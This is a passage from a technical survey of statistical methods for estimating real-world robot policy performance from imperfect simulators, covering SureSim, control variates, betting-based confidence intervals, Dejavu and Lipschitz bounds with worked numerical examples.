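The correlation is exactly 1, and engineers would be right to choose policy A. But if they expect it to succeed 95% of the time, they will see seven times as many failures as they expected. Any valid transfer bound for these policies must still be at least 0.3. Real trials of one policy would reveal the error, but engineers could apply the same correction to the other two only if they knew the error was constant.

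PolaRiS and SimFoundry tested policies that had learned from real data, so training had not adapted them to the simulator's errors. Training in the simulator can favour policies that exploit those errors, as in the earlier example of the robot hand and the trapped ball. A high correlation between simulated and real scores for existing policies therefore doesn't confirm the ranking assumption behind SCORE.

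Jain et al. and Ranawaka et al. also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all policies. SimFoundry's value was 0.018, so its ranking errors involved policies with similar real success rates.

The mean maximum rank violation also ignores constant errors, but it handles near ties better than a correlation does. Suppose three policies have real scores of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and the simulator gives them 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. The correlation is −1, although no score is off by more than 0.02. The mean maximum rank violation is 0.017. Researchers could use the same trials to report the average absolute gap between simulated and real scores, and this gap would be easier to compare with a Lipschitz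 bound than either measure.

### Correcting the simulator's bias

To estimate the real score of one particular policy, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, starts by drawing test conditions at random, such as objects and their positions. It runs the policy in a simulated copy of each condition, giving a score F. Engineers then pick n of the conditions at random and run the real robot in those as well, giving a score Y. The average of Y − F over these pairs estimates how far the simulator is off, and adding it to the average of N further simulations gives

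estimate = (1/N) Σ F_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − F_i).

The simulator's average cancels out, so the estimate is correct on average no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. SureSim's main version averages F over all n + N simulated runs instead of only the N additional ones.

In one experiment, Badithela and colleagues trained a robot arm to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects. Over 60 objects, the average score was 0.246 on the real arm and 0.188 in simulation. The average over another 700 simulated objects was 0.174. Adding the 0.058 difference between the first two averages gives a corrected estimate of 0.232.

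The variance of the estimate is Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N, where Y and F are the policy's real and simulated scores, n is the number of real trials, and N is the number of simulations. Running many simulations makes the second term negligible, but only more real trials reduce the first. Simulation therefore helps only if Y − F has a lower variance than Y. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, the correlation between them must be above 0.5.

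This correlation is across conditions for one policy, whereas the SIMPLER, PolaRiS and SimFoundry studies measured correlation across policies. A simulator may rank policies correctly without predicting which objects a given policy will drop.

Badithela and colleagues also tested π0, a generalist policy, after fine-tuning it to put seven kinds of object in a box. Each row in the table uses 60 real trials. The last column compares SureSim with the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow interval without simulation.

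| Experiment | Correlation | Variance of Y | Variance of Y − F | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last row, the average score was 0.983 in reality and 0.932 in simulation. These averages are close, but the simulator didn't predict which of the few difficult cases would go wrong, so using it would have made the estimate less precise. A bound on the average gap could still have been useful here, because it does not depend on correlation across conditions.

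### Confidence intervals from betting

Badithela and colleagues calculate their intervals with a betting method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores will lie on one side of m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method excludes every m for which the capital reaches 20.

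Suppose the gambler tests whether a policy fails at least 30% of the time. A fair bet multiplies the capital by 1.3 after each success and by 0.3 after each failure. Twelve successes in a row multiply the capital by about 23, which excludes a failure rate of 30% or more with 95% confidence.

The resulting interval is valid for any number of trials, provided that the scores have known limits and the conditions are independent draws from the distribution of interest. SureSim narrowed the average 90% confidence interval for the tomato policy from 0.187 to 0.160, a reduction of about 14%. The variances in the table suggest a reduction of about a quarter for large samples. SureSim's reduction is smaller because its guarantee also holds for small samples.

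The experiments met the condition on random draws only approximately. The real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, but the additional simulated objects came from a public library. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 on simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The formula treats this difference as chance variation, so the estimate falls from the real average of 0.825 to 0.777. If the library objects are harder, the estimate is too low for the original collection. Badithela and colleagues removed objects that had no counterpart in the real set, but point out that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

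### Simulation as a control variate

A correction can also depend on how informative the simulator is. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses simulation as a control variate, a second quantity that correlates with the one of interest and is cheap to average. If the chosen test objects happen to be easier than usual in simulation, they are probably also easier in reality, so the real average should be adjusted downwards. The standard formula is

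estimate = average of Y − β · (average of F in the pairs − average of F in many simulations).

With β = 1, this is the same formula as SureSim's. The variance is lowest when β = Cov(Y, F)/Var(F). With unlimited simulation, this choice reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of using real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across conditions. The number of real trials needed for the same precision therefore falls by a fraction ρ².

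| Correlation ρ | Real trials saved |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

These are theoretical limits for large samples with a known β. *Sim2Val* reports markedly better sample efficiency in tests on automated driving and four-legged robots.

Engineers have to estimate β and the remaining variance from the same few real trials. Badithela and colleagues explain that *Sim2Val* computes its interval with Chebyshev's inequality, which requires an upper limit on the true variance. An estimate from a small sample can be too low, which makes the interval too narrow. When they used one simulator as a stand-in for reality, the interval could contain the true average less often as they added more simulations.

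Chebyshev's inequality also gives wide intervals at high confidence. Suppose the success rate is about 50% and engineers run 100 real trials. Even with a known variance, the 95% interval extends 0.22 on either side of the estimate without simulation, and 0.10 with simulation if simulated and real scores have a correlation of 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded scores, gives 0.14 without simulation. Chebyshev's inequality with simulation needs a correlation of about 0.8 to match that width.

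### Simulators that weight real trials

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026) compute the final estimate as an average of the real scores, weighted by bets. Before each real trial, a bank of simulators predicts whether the score will be above or below the current estimate. The bet is larger when the prediction is far from the current estimate and the simulators' variance is small.

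Chen and colleagues prove that this weighted average has a lower expected squared error than the ordinary average exactly when its reduction in variance exceeds its squared bias. If the trials are independent and the weights do not depend on the outcomes, the weighted average never has a lower error, because the squares of n weights that add up to 1 sum to at least 1/n. For independent trials, any gain must therefore come from weights that depend on the outcomes, and such weights can introduce bias.

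The test used a robot arm that moved a bucket to a target. The "simulators" were invented probability distributions with no connection to the robot, yet most banks of them gave more accurate estimates than the ordinary average, particularly in later rounds. A bank skewed towards one end of the scale did not help. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the 90 test sequences were overlapping stretches of 30 trials from the same 119, so neighbouring sequences shared 29 trials, and the reference value also came from these 119 trials.

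The gambler's wealth provides a check on whether the simulators have a predictive advantage. If they have none, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 after a fixed number of rounds. Chen and colleagues caution that this is not the probability of beating the ordinary average. It also doesn't limit the error of the estimate, so the method can't replace a confidence interval when safety depends on the result.

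### Bounds from simulated runs

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) start by assuming that the simulator is exact, which would make real trials unnecessary. They treat the total cost of each simulated run as one random number, so their bounds do not depend on how complex the robot or the policy is. From independent runs, they calculate upper bounds on the average cost, a chosen quantile of the cost, the average of the worst outcomes, and the probability of failure. For example, if 1,000 simulated runs produce no failures, the failure probability in the simulator is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

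To extend the bounds to reality, Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulated cumulative distribution curve lies at most α above the real one at any point. The upper bound on the failure probability then rises by α. In the example, α = 0.05 gives a bound of 5.3%, and more simulated runs cannot bring it below 5%.

Like total variation, α can be insensitive to the size of an error. If the cost is the stopping distance in the original braking test, α is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if every real stop were only a millimetre longer than the simulated one. For a failure probability, α is an upper limit on how much more often the policy fails in reality than in simulation. Measuring α takes real trials of the policy, which would give the real failure rate directly, so the simulated bound saves trials only if engineers can justify α from earlier experience.

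Vincent and colleagues also correct for choosing among policies. If engineers calculate a 95% limit for each of 100 policies and choose the policy with the lowest, the confidence in that limit can fall to 0.95^100, or 0.6%. To restore 95% confidence, each limit must hold with about 99.95% confidence. For 1,000 runs without a failure, this raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.75%. Tests with a simulated robot hand manipulating an egg confirmed that the correction was necessary. The correction covers only chance variation between simulated runs, so α must still hold for whichever policy the engineers choose.

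### Testing a new policy with an old policy's runs

Real trials of an untested policy may be dangerous. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) avoid such trials by using real runs of an older policy that is already safe. Their method, Dejavu, estimates how a new policy trained in simulation would have scored in those runs.

Importance weighting estimates a new policy's average penalty from an old policy's data by giving more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one. Suppose the old policy brakes early 80% of the time and late 20% of the time, while the new policy brakes early 60% of the time and late 40%. Early braking then gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and late braking gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. If the average penalty is 0.1 for early braking and 0.3 for late braking, the old policy's average penalty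 is 0.14. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.18, which equals the new policy's average penalty.

A run's weight is the product of its ratios at each step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800, so one run could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore penalizes large departures from the old policy during training and caps the weights. If the cap takes effect, the estimated cost can be too low, which is the more dangerous error. The guarantee assumes that the cap never takes effect.

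Dejavu uses the betting method to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's cost and deploys the policy only if this limit is within the budget. Engineers can check the limit after every batch of runs and stop as soon as it is low enough, because the method remains valid at every sample size.

Repeated updates create another problem, because if each test has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, a mistake becomes likely over many tests. The simplest remedy gives the first test half of a fixed error budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so that the shares add up to the whole budget. Dejavu also passes on part of the budget after a successful test and reuses real runs after a failed one. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was limited to at most 10%, including 2.5% for the first policy.

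This guarantee does not depend on the simulator's quality. A bad simulator produces policies that fail the test or need more real data to pass. When variance dominates, halving the margin between a policy's expected cost and the budget roughly quadruples the data needed. The guarantee requires bounded costs, independent runs, unchanged real dynamics, a safe first policy, and candidate policies trained without the real runs later used to test them.

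Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, using a second version of each environment in place of reality. Dejavu stayed within its error limit and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe. SPiDR did not train on data from the second environment, but its penalty was tuned to each task. Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps in two of the tasks, which would take a robot acting 20 times a second almost six days. Tangri and Calliess call this need for data Dejavu's main limitation.

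### Comparison with a Lipschitz bound

For one policy under fixed conditions, a Lipschitz bound competes with simply running real trials. Let the scores lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent real trials is within

√(ln(40)/(2n))

of the true average with 95% confidence. For 100 trials, this half-width is 0.136. A Lipschitz bound places the real average within L · W1 of the simulated average, which engineers can estimate very accurately with enough simulated runs. The Lipschitz bound therefore gives a narrower interval only if L · W1 is below 0.136.

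The next table expresses bounds from earlier examples as a fraction of the score range and shows how many real trials would give the same precision.

| Example | Lipschitz bound | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Peg with 1 mm of noise | 0.04 | 1,153 |
| Lane-keeping car, K = 0.9 | 0.065 | 437 |
| Braking test, original scorer | 0.15 | 82 |
| Lane-keeping car, K = 1 | 0.19 | 52 |
| Braking test, stricter scorer | 0.30 | 21 |

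Matching the bound for the peg would take more than a thousand trials, but all these examples assume that the distance between simulation and reality is known. If engineers have to replay 100 real runs to estimate W1, they can score the same runs directly. More trials also keep shrinking the Hoeffding interval, but they can't bring L · W1 below its true value. Exact methods give even tighter intervals when the success rate is near 0 or 1. For example, if all 100 trials succeed, the true success rate is at least 97% with 95% confidence.

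A Lipschitz bound is more useful when engineers want to use many scorers, because one estimate of W1 works for all of them. Hoeffding intervals can also cover many scorers at once, but only if the engineers choose the scorers before seeing the data. Covering more scorers widens the intervals moderately. With 100 trials, intervals that cover 1,000 scorers together have a half-width of 0.23.

### Conditions that change after the trials

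An interval from real trials applies to new runs only if their conditions come from the same distribution as those of the trials. Suppose engineers run 80 braking tests on dry roads and 20 on wet ones, and the car is then driven in a region where half the roads are wet. They can average the dry and wet results separately and weight the two averages equally, but the interval for the 20 wet tests alone has a half-width of 0.30.

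A correction for simulator bias can fail in the same way. Suppose the simulator's scores are 0.1 too low on dry roads and 0.4 too high on wet ones. With the original mix of 80% dry roads, the errors average to zero. With equal numbers of dry and wet roads, the simulated average is 0.15 too high. Separate corrections for each type of road would avoid this, but they need enough real trials on each type.

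A Lipschitz constant can extend trial results to untested conditions. Suppose a robot's success probability changes by at most 0.05 per kilogram of difference in parcel weight, and engineers have tested it on 100 parcels from one warehouse. Shipping records show that the distribution of parcel weights at a second warehouse differs from the first by 0.8 kg in W1 distance. If nothing else differs, the success rate there can differ by at most 0.04, so the half-width of the confidence interval grows from 0.136 to 0.176. This calculation uses no simulator, but engineers still have to justify the limit of 0.05 per kilogram.

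If engineers retrain the policy, they need new trials, unless the new policy acts similarly enough for Dejavu to reuse the old ones. The multi-step bounds still apply with a recalculated K, as long as Δ covers every state and action.

Wear changes a robot's dynamics after the earlier trials, so Dejavu's assumption that the dynamics stay the same fails. A Lipschitz bound can account for wear if engineers can put an upper limit on its effect at each step. If worn steering shifts the lane-keeping car's next position by up to one more centimetre, Δ at most doubles, and so does the bound on lost reward.
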